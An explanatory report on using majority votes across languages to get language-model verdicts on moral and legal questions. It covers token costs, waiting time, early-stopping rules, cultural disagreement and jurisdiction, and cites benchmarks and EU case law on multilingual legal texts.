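The median language took 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the model family, partly because of text length. The French translations, for example, had 18% more characters than the English originals, and the tokenizers also split French into smaller pieces.

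The number of tokens a language takes relative to English can vary greatly between models. A Hindi question takes a third more tokens than an English one with Gemma 3, but four and a half times as many with Qwen3. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o, most Indian languages take 1.6 to 2.6 times as many tokens as English, while Odia and Santali take 5 to 14 times as many.

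Prices per token aren't comparable between providers. Serval found that Anthropic's current Claude models split the English sentences into about 84,000 tokens, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator asks a question in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. In English, the question and its instructions take 500 tokens, of which 300 describe the scenario. The model replies with a short reason and a letter, which take 100 tokens in English. The operator has already translated the instructions, so each translation request contains only the scenario and 50 tokens of directions.

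Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro in September 2026, according to Serval. The example assumes $12 per million output tokens, since output usually costs more. It also uses the Gemma 3 ratios, as Serval did in his Gemini simulation.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four translations | 1,400 | 1,554 | $21.40 |
| Five verdicts | 3,090 | 618 | $13.60 |
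| Whole vote | 4,490 | 2,172 | $35.00 |
| One verdict in English | 500 | 100 | $2.20 |

The vote costs about 16 times as much as asking once in English. Translation accounts for more than half of that cost, because the model writes out the whole scenario four times. Without translation, the vote costs about six times as much as asking once in English. Input alone costs $8.98 per 1,000 questions for the vote and $1.00 for the single English question, and these figures don't depend on the assumed output price.

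If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in English before each verdict, at the same output price, 1,000 questions cost about $155 with the vote and about $26 with a single verdict. The ratio falls to about six because translation is now a small part of the cost.

Cost may not matter much for a few thousand short questions, but it matters more for long legal documents. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens. A case file of 150,000 tokens in English would take about 211,500 in French and cross that limit, so reading it would cost $0.85 instead of $0.30. If the model has to translate the file first, generating the translation costs far more than reading the file.

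### Waiting time

Running calls in parallel costs the same as running them in sequence, but the user waits less. Suppose a translation takes two seconds and a verdict takes four. Four translations and five verdicts take 28 seconds in sequence. If every language runs in parallel, the vote takes about six seconds, two more than a single English verdict.

The slowest language sets the waiting time. If each verdict has a 5% chance of a long delay, at least one of five will be delayed 23% of the time. An operator can set a time limit, but then has to count any late verdict as missing. Methods such as SEMJ are slower because each round has to wait for all the verdicts from the previous one.

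### Asking fewer languages

Stopping once the result is settled can save about a third of the verdicts. In a five-language vote with two options, three matching verdicts are enough. If each language independently gives the more common verdict 90% of the time, the first three match in 73% of cases. A fourth verdict settles another 22.1%, and only 4.9% need all five. The average is

3(0.730) + 4(0.221) + 5(0.049) ≈ 3.3

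The result is always the same as if all five had voted, so this saving doesn't affect accuracy. But the model has to answer in one language at a time, so the user waits longer. A compromise is to ask in three languages in parallel, and in the other two only if the first three answers disagree.

Asking the question in two languages first is cheaper still. If both answers give the same verdict, the operator accepts it. If not, the operator adds languages until one verdict has three votes. This can give a different result from the full vote, because the first two answers may agree on a verdict that the other three would all have contradicted.

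| Rule | Average verdicts at 90% | Average verdicts at 70% | Results that differ from the full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask all five | 5 | 5 | none |
| Stop when three match | 3.3 | 3.9 | none |
| Ask three, then two more if needed | 3.5 | 4.3 | none |
| Ask two, then more if they disagree | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.8% at 90%, 4.4% at 70% |

The 90% column assumes that two languages agree on 82% of questions, as English and Spanish did in Farid and colleagues' tests. In practice, many languages will disagree at once on hard questions, so most of the savings will come from easy questions.

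If the model makes mostly the same mistakes in the first two languages, its answers will agree on wrong verdicts and the vote will stop too soon. If it answers almost at random in one of them, the two answers will disagree so often that stopping early will save little.

Stopping early also saves translations if the operator orders each one only when it's needed. In the price example, stopping when three verdicts match would reduce the average cost from $35 to about $21 per 1,000 questions, and asking in two languages first would reduce it to about $14.

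With larger sets of languages, it may be worth stopping before the majority is certain, as Komiyama and colleagues' program does. A simplified version for two options starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely. After three matching answers, the probability that the leader would still win after unlimited samples is 93.75%, and after five it is 98.4%. These figures assume that all the answers come from the same source. Three matching verdicts in Spanish, French and Italian would justify less confidence about the verdicts in Hindi and Chinese, so the order of the languages should be random or deliberately mixed.

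*Tool-Augmented Hybrid Ensemble Reasoning with Distillation for Bilingual Mathematical Problem Solving* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger saving for a system that combines three models. The system stops voting when the answers are nearly unanimous or when the spread of answers stops changing. This cut the average number of voting rounds from 48 to 23 and kept 98% of the accuracy gain. The second condition is risky for close moral questions, because an even split can also stop changing. The evidence comes only from mathematics, where the easy problems settle quickly.

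### Reusing translations or choosing one language

An operator who makes four requests per language can use the same translation of the scenario for all four. In the price example, the vote would then cost about $76 per 1,000 questions, and the share spent on translation would fall from 61% to 28%. Stored translations can also be reused when many users submit the same standard question, but not when each user describes a personal dispute.

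Paying people to translate every question may not be worthwhile. On the science questions, Gao and colleagues found that votes over four random languages were 0.1 to 0.5 points more accurate with machine translations than with human ones. The difference is too small to show that machine translation is better, but human translation had no measured benefit in that setting. Moral and legal wording is more delicate, so this result only weakly supports skipping checks on a sample of the translations.

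Using one well-chosen language may give the largest saving. In Diskind and colleagues' experiments, having the model pick one language was only 0.3 points less accurate than a majority vote over many languages on facts tied to one language, and one or two points less accurate on general facts. An operator could test this approach on legal questions about a named country before paying for a vote.

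### Choosing a set on a small sample

A labelled sample of a few hundred questions is enough to rule out poor language sets, though not to rank good ones precisely.

1. Collect questions like those that users send, including long and untidy ones, and record who supplied the labels. Put half aside for the final test.
2. List six to eight candidate languages. Leave out any for which nobody can check the instructions.
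3. On the first half, collect verdicts in every language. Record the accuracy, the missing verdicts, the tokens used and the language in which the model reasons.
4. For each language, count the questions it gets right when the best single language is wrong, and those it gets wrong when the best language is right. Drop languages that correct almost nothing.
5. Compare a few sets of three and five languages. Don't search every combination, because the winner will owe too much to luck.
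6. Choose one set and freeze it, along with the rules for ties and weights.
7. On the second half, compare it with one verdict in the best single language, and with a single-language vote that costs the same. In the price example, the five-language vote costs as much as 15 or 16 English answers, or six if the translations already exist. Use an odd number to avoid ties.
8. Look only at the questions on which the two methods differ. Suppose the multilingual vote corrects nine verdicts and spoils five. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 42% of the time, so that isn't good evidence of an improvement. A split of twelve to two would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.
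9. If two sets do about equally well, use the cheaper one. If the single-language vote does as well as both, use that instead, unless the aim is to give every user the same verdict. In that case, also compare it with translating every question into the best single language.

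## When a majority verdict answers a moral or legal question

A vote across seven languages can come out five to two for "wrong" on very different kinds of question. If nearly everyone agrees on the answer, the model has probably made a mistake in the other two languages. If people are deeply divided, the majority verdict may hide the division. A legal question usually depends on the law of one country, whichever language the user writes in. Some laws have official texts in several languages, and courts have rules for what to do when the texts conflict.

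### Moral questions with wide agreement

Suppose a user asks whether it's wrong for a building inspector to take a bribe to approve an unsafe school. If the model answers "not wrong" in one language out of seven, it has probably misread the question. It's much less likely that speakers of that language approve of such bribes, so it's reasonable to treat that answer as an error, which a majority vote will remove.

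*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates issues of this kind from contested ones. Its benchmark, X-Value, has 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages on public issues such as migration, religion and bioethics. Models must judge whether each answer expresses appropriate values.

Native speakers labelled each issue as global or regional, depending on whether it still mattered outside its original cultural setting. They then labelled it as consensus or pluralism. A consensus issue has a broad basis in law, science or ethical convention, so people within its scope largely agree. A pluralism issue has no single accepted standard, and people reach different conclusions depending on their beliefs.

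A majority vote across languages can give the wrong answer when the right one depends on the region. In Japan, for example, it is plainly rude to keep outdoor shoes on in someone's home. If a model answers that this is acceptable in five of seven languages, the majority verdict will be bad advice for a user in Tokyo. Naming the place in the question would help more than adding languages.

A model can make the same mistake in every language, so even a clear consensus can be wrong. Chen and colleagues tested ten leading models, first with only a definition of appropriate values. The models approved 88 to 97% of the appropriate answers but caught only 55 to 69% of the inappropriate ones. A detailed checklist raised the range of overall accuracy from 69–76% to 74–83%. But GPT-5.2 then rejected 63% of the appropriate answers, because it had to reject any answer that failed a single check. The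 checklist had shifted its errors from approving too much to rejecting too much, and a vote that used the same checklist in every language would probably keep that bias.

Accuracy also varied between languages. With the definition alone, GPT-5.2 scored 57% in Chinese and 83% in Spanish, while Qwen-3.5-Plus scored 63% in English and 77% in Thai. But X-Value, like UniMoral, has different questions in each language, so these scores would make poor weights for a vote. Testing a vote on those questions would also require translating them.

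### Contested moral questions

X-Value has different standards for consensus issues and contested ("pluralism") issues. On a consensus issue, an answer has to uphold the accepted position, avoid excusing misconduct and not steer the reader through selective information. On a pluralism issue, it has to respect local laws and feelings, include the main viewpoints and not push one side. A bare verdict of "wrong" could meet the consensus standard but would probably fail the pluralism standard, even if the model gave it in every language.

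Chen and colleagues give the example of LGBT issues, which people in the United States may treat as a matter of individual rights and people in many Arab countries may see as a violation of traditional morality. To estimate how common such conflicts are, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 answers while playing people from ten countries. Every pair of personas agreed on less than 90% of the answers, and four pairs agreed on less than 70%: Arabic and German, Arabic and French, Russian and German, and Russian and French.

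If each persona had approved half of the answers, an agreement of 70% would give a kappa of only 0.4. But Gemini played all ten people, so the results show what it associates with each nationality, and it may exaggerate the differences. Asking a model to play a German is also different from asking it a question in German.

People disagree about what it means when a model's answers differ between languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, argue that giving the same answer in every language can be robustness or distortion, depending on the subject. A model should give the same answer to a sum in every language. But societies differ over divorce, and a model trained on texts from many of them might be expected to reflect those differences. If it does, a single majority verdict discards cultural information.

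The opposing view is that most of these differences are errors, as many of the low Arabic and Hindi scores in Farid and colleagues' tests seemed to be.

Vicario and colleagues tested whether the differences match those between real populations. They gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about how justifiable an action is, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the surveys' own wording in each language, asked every question ten times and averaged the replies. For countries where people had answered in several languages, the researchers weighted the model's scores by each language's share of the questionnaires.

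The model's answers did vary by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Overall, the differences between Western countries and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. The pattern depended on the topic:

- On benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax evasion and bribery, the model was harsher than the public in most countries, and its answers hardly varied.
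- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, it stayed close to typical Western answers in every language, although public opinion varies widely.
- On political violence, people in all the countries were mostly opposed, but the model's answers varied more and were often near the middle of the scale.

(The paper is inconsistent about the second group. It describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but answers close to Western ones should usually be more permissive.)

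These results show that the margin of a vote across languages is not a reliable sign of whether people disagree about a question. The answers in different languages agreed more than people do on abortion, and less than people do on political violence. A rule that returns "no settled answer" after a close vote would miss contested questions on which the model gives the same answer in every language.

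The study covers one older model and a small set of questions, so newer models may behave differently. The model's answers weren't an accurate record of cultural differences, so the study gives little support to the idea that a vote destroys such a record. A single verdict can still mislead, because users told that euthanasia is "acceptable, by five languages to two" may take this as a measure of human opinion. An account of the main positions would be more useful, along with the local law if the user needs it.

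Someone still has to decide which questions are contested. Surveys can help with common topics, and people from the affected communities can judge others. Leaving the decision to a model is risky, because in X-Value, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes required balance on topics where the local culture had a broad consensus. The benchmark may also understate how hard the decision is, because the researchers replaced items when their native speakers' judgments could not be reconciled.

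### A vote as a poll of the world's speakers

Someone might defend a multilingual vote on a contested question as a rough poll, in which the majority verdict shows what most of the world thinks. This defense works only if the model's verdict in each language matches the views of that language's speakers.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* tested this match for one kind of dilemma, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two groups to save. The researchers wrote 460 scenarios and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They compared the models' choices with about 40 million choices people had made in an online experiment called the Moral Machine.

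The scenarios varied six factors: species, number of lives, gender, age, fitness and social status. For each factor, the researchers calculated how often a model chose one side, such as the young over the old. If m is the model's share for a factor and h is the human share, the misalignment is

M = √Σᵢ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

A score of 0 means a perfect match, and the maximum is √6, or about 2.45. Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, which equals a gap of about 25 percentage points on every factor.

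Most models matched human preferences no better in languages with more speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest to human preferences overall, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, but 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This is encouraging for equal treatment, but a poll would need a much closer match. The groups of languages in which the model behaved similarly also don't look cultural. English, for instance, was grouped with Finnish and Chinese.

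The measure can also reward indecision. If people favour one side 60% of the time on each factor, a model that chooses at random would score 0.24, while one that always chooses the more popular side would score a worse 0.98. GPT-4o-mini did badly partly because it nearly always chose the same side on a given factor.

Majority voting pushes a model towards this kind of one-sidedness because it amplifies any preference the model has. Even if the model matched people perfectly, choosing to save the younger person 60% of the time in every language, the vote would tend to hide the 40% who disagreed, a minority that a poll should report.

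Languages are also a poor substitute for populations. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, 86% of Kenyan questionnaires and 55% of Nigerian ones were in English. In twelve countries and territories in the Americas, all the questionnaires were in Spanish. One English vote would therefore have to represent people in Britain, Kenya and Nigeria, and one Spanish vote would have to represent people in Mexico and Chile. Weighting each vote by the language's number of speakers would not separate these populations.

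A weaker claim is that a language reflects its speakers' circumstances to some extent. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this with questions about bribery, tax evasion and similar conduct. An unofficial payment for a permit is hard to excuse where officials are honest, but people may judge it less harshly where officials refuse to issue permits without one. If such attitudes shape the texts written in a language, they might also shape a model's verdicts.

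Powdthavee had six models rate how acceptable various actions were, in nine languages including Danish and Bengali. In the first study, the questions stated the institutional setting explicitly, and none of the predicted effects appeared in 48,128 ratings. The second study used 15 scenarios that also stated the setting explicitly, 15 that left it unclear whether institutions worked, and nine about private matters such as deceiving a friend.

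The languages differed more on the unclear scenarios than on the private ones, but the main planned comparison, between the unclear and explicit scenarios, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Powdthavee also compared the differences between languages with differences in corruption, the rule of law and press freedom where the languages are spoken. The correlation was 0.16 for the unclear scenarios, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It rose to 0.52 (p = 0.03) when he left out Chinese, but he did this after seeing that Chinese did not fit the pattern, and he describes the analysis as exploratory.

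The differences were also small. Even on the unclear scenario with the most disagreement, the standard deviation between languages was 0.34 points on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote most of the versions in other languages, so wording may account for some of the differences. Answers in a language may still reflect its speakers' experience with institutions, but the study doesn't justify treating a verdict in Bengali as the view of Bengali speakers.

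If a question leaves out important circumstances, the model may assume different ones in different languages. When a question is about paying an official, for example, an operator can ask the user whether the official is demanding money for a permit the applicant is already entitled to, and include the answer in every language version. The verdicts are then more likely to be about the same case.

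### Legal questions under one country's law

A tenant's rights depend on which country's law applies, not on the language she asks in, so a model has to identify the country before it can explain those rights. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* is one of the few studies of this step.

A 2026 audit found that the language of the question affects which country the model answers for, and that this can be the wrong country even when the answer is fluent and plausible.

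Suppose someone asks in English how much of their savings is protected if a bank fails, without naming a country. The model may answer $250,000, the limit in the United States. If an operator translates the question into French, the model may assume France and answer €100,000. Each answer is correct for its country, so a majority vote would only show which country the model assumed more often.

The same can happen with yes-or-no questions. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China and Germany, the contract may need approval from a parent or guardian. In California, it takes effect without a parent's approval, though the minor may be able to cancel it. If a model is asked in Chinese, German and English and applies these three laws, the vote will be two to one that approval is necessary. A teenager in California would get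 the wrong answer, although each verdict was correct under the law applied.

*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to information requests, treats the country as unknown unless the question contains an explicit clue. "Medicare" or a W-2 tax form points to the United States, while "NHS" or "Universal Credit" points to another country. Without such a clue, an answer loses credit if it presents American agencies, dollar limits or employment rules as universal. Translation can remove these clues, for example by turning "NHS" into a general term for public healthcare. The operator should therefore identify the country before translating and name it in every version of the question.

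Naming the user's country may not be enough in a cross-border dispute. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the court that can hear a case from the law that governs it. For instance, an Austrian court may have to apply German law to a contract. The question should name the governing law if the user knows it. Otherwise, the model should first answer the separate legal question of which law applies.

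Yang and colleagues' results show how well models can do when the law is named. Their benchmark has 6,149 questions based on 385 sets of facts, with answers under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one task, the model answers under a single named law. In another, it matches several possible conclusions to the three laws. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got entirely right.

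| Model | One named law | Matching conclusions to three laws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 27.6% |

When one law was named, these models made almost no errors for a vote to correct. The questions may be easier than real ones, though, because the researchers kept only those on which three other models agreed. Legal professionals then checked the answers.

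Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching task that models often confuse legal systems. That seems plausible for Llama, but GPT-5.6's result is odd. The model matched each of the three laws correctly 47 to 51% of the time, and all three 44% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all three right only about 11% of the time. Its replies were therefore mostly either entirely right or entirely wrong, which could also happen if it misunderstood the answer format. Both tasks name the law, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model assumes the wrong country.

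A correct assumption about which country a question concerns is of little use if the model can't accurately describe that country's law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked three models the same questions in English and Arabic. Some were about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and others were about Saudi Arabia's data-protection law.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic | Questions on the GDPR | Questions on Saudi law |
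|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 63% | 58% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS | 55% | 64% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini | 76% | 65% | 93% | 46% |

Changing which law the questions covered altered accuracy by 47 to 60 percentage points, while changing the language altered it by 5 to 11 points, and English did not always do better. On questions designed to tempt the models into inventing citations, they did so at almost the same rate in English (30%) and Arabic (31%). Adding more languages to the vote is unlikely to supply a Saudi rule that the model never learned. Giving the model the text of the law is a more direct remedy, though Yang and colleagues found that retrieving legal sources improved answers only in some settings and did little to improve the combined quality of answers and citations.

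Other legal benchmarks provide less evidence about the effect of language. For *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected 7,537 questions in English and German from law exams at the University of Zurich. They didn't translate the questions, to avoid changing their legal meaning. Because the English and German questions are different, a difference in accuracy could come from the exams rather than the language.

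*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested small Llama models and two versions of Gemini Flash on legal and general tasks, with 15 languages in all. English usually gave the most stable results but not always the most accurate ones. The models tended to perform better in languages whose grammar resembles that of English. These models are now old, but the results are another reason to test the candidate languages on the relevant law before choosing one.

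When a question falls under one named law, a majority vote can show which reading of that law the model gives most often across languages. The vote may correct a mistake in one translation, but it can't make up for a missing statute or establish which country's law applies.

### Laws with several authentic languages

Some laws have more than one authoritative text. A treaty, for example, may be equally binding in English and French. Interpreting such a law involves comparing its texts, but courts don't settle differences by counting how many texts support each reading.

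Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each authentic text of a treaty has equal authority unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic text. If a comparison reveals a difference, they first apply the ordinary rules of interpretation, which consider the wording, context and purpose. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

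If a treaty is authentic only in English and French, translations into other languages add no authority. A vote that also includes Hindi, Arabic and Swahili gives the three unofficial translations more votes than the two binding texts. A vote between only the binding texts would be tied if they disagreed.

The European Union takes a similar approach to its legislation on a larger scale. It has 24 official languages, which its Court of Justice describes as having equal status. Mondaq's *Language Inconsistencies in EU Regulations* quotes the Court's 1977 judgment in *Bouchereau*, which requires all the language versions to be interpreted uniformly. When the versions differ, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

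Counting language versions may not produce a majority, as *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969) shows. The case concerned cheap butter for people on welfare, under rules written in the Community's four official languages at the time. Two versions, including the German one, required a coupon with the buyer's name, while the other two required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. The Court chose the less strict reading because it was enough to achieve the scheme's purpose.

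In *Ferriere Nord* (1997), the Italian text of the ban on anti-competitive agreements appeared to require both an anti-competitive object and an anti-competitive effect, while every other version required only one. The Court followed the other versions, even though the Italian text was clear on its own. A majority vote among the official texts would have given the same result.

That agreement doesn't make counting the legal rule. *Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making* cites a 2018 text from the Court according to which nothing follows from most language versions using a particular wording. This makes sense because the institutions began with four languages and now use 24, so under a counting rule, new translations could change the meaning of an old law without any legislator deciding to do so.

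The Court's approach also has drawbacks. Szabados, in *The Role of Language in Legal Interpretation*, questions how well relying on purpose and context serves legal certainty. Van der Jeught (2025), in *The Multilingualism Paradox*, points out that people can't rely solely on the version in their own language, although the EU publishes its laws in many languages partly so that they can find out their rights. A person may read a clear rule and later learn that a court interprets it differently because of the other versions.

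This is a reason for a model to consult several languages. Ćapeta (2009) notes in *Multilingual Law and Judicial Interpretation in the EU* that the Court has treated language comparison as a necessary step in some cases, including *CILFIT*. But the usual method of multilingual voting doesn't make this comparison. If an operator translates the English text of a regulation into six languages, all six translations are based on the English wording. In a case like *Ferriere Nord*, the vote would not include the Italian wording that caused the dispute.

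The operator should instead give the model the official texts and have it list any differences in meaning. Comparing separate verdicts based on each text can help find these differences, and a single dissenting verdict deserves attention even if it would lose the vote. The model can then compare the possible readings with the purpose and structure of the law, and a lawyer who reads the relevant languages can check the result.

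Judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union follow a different rule from EU legislation. According to its *Multilingualism Policy*, judges usually draft them in French, and translators then produce a version in the language of the case. That version is the authentic one and takes priority if the others differ. To answer a question about what a judgment means, the operator should therefore use that version, however many of the others agree with each other.
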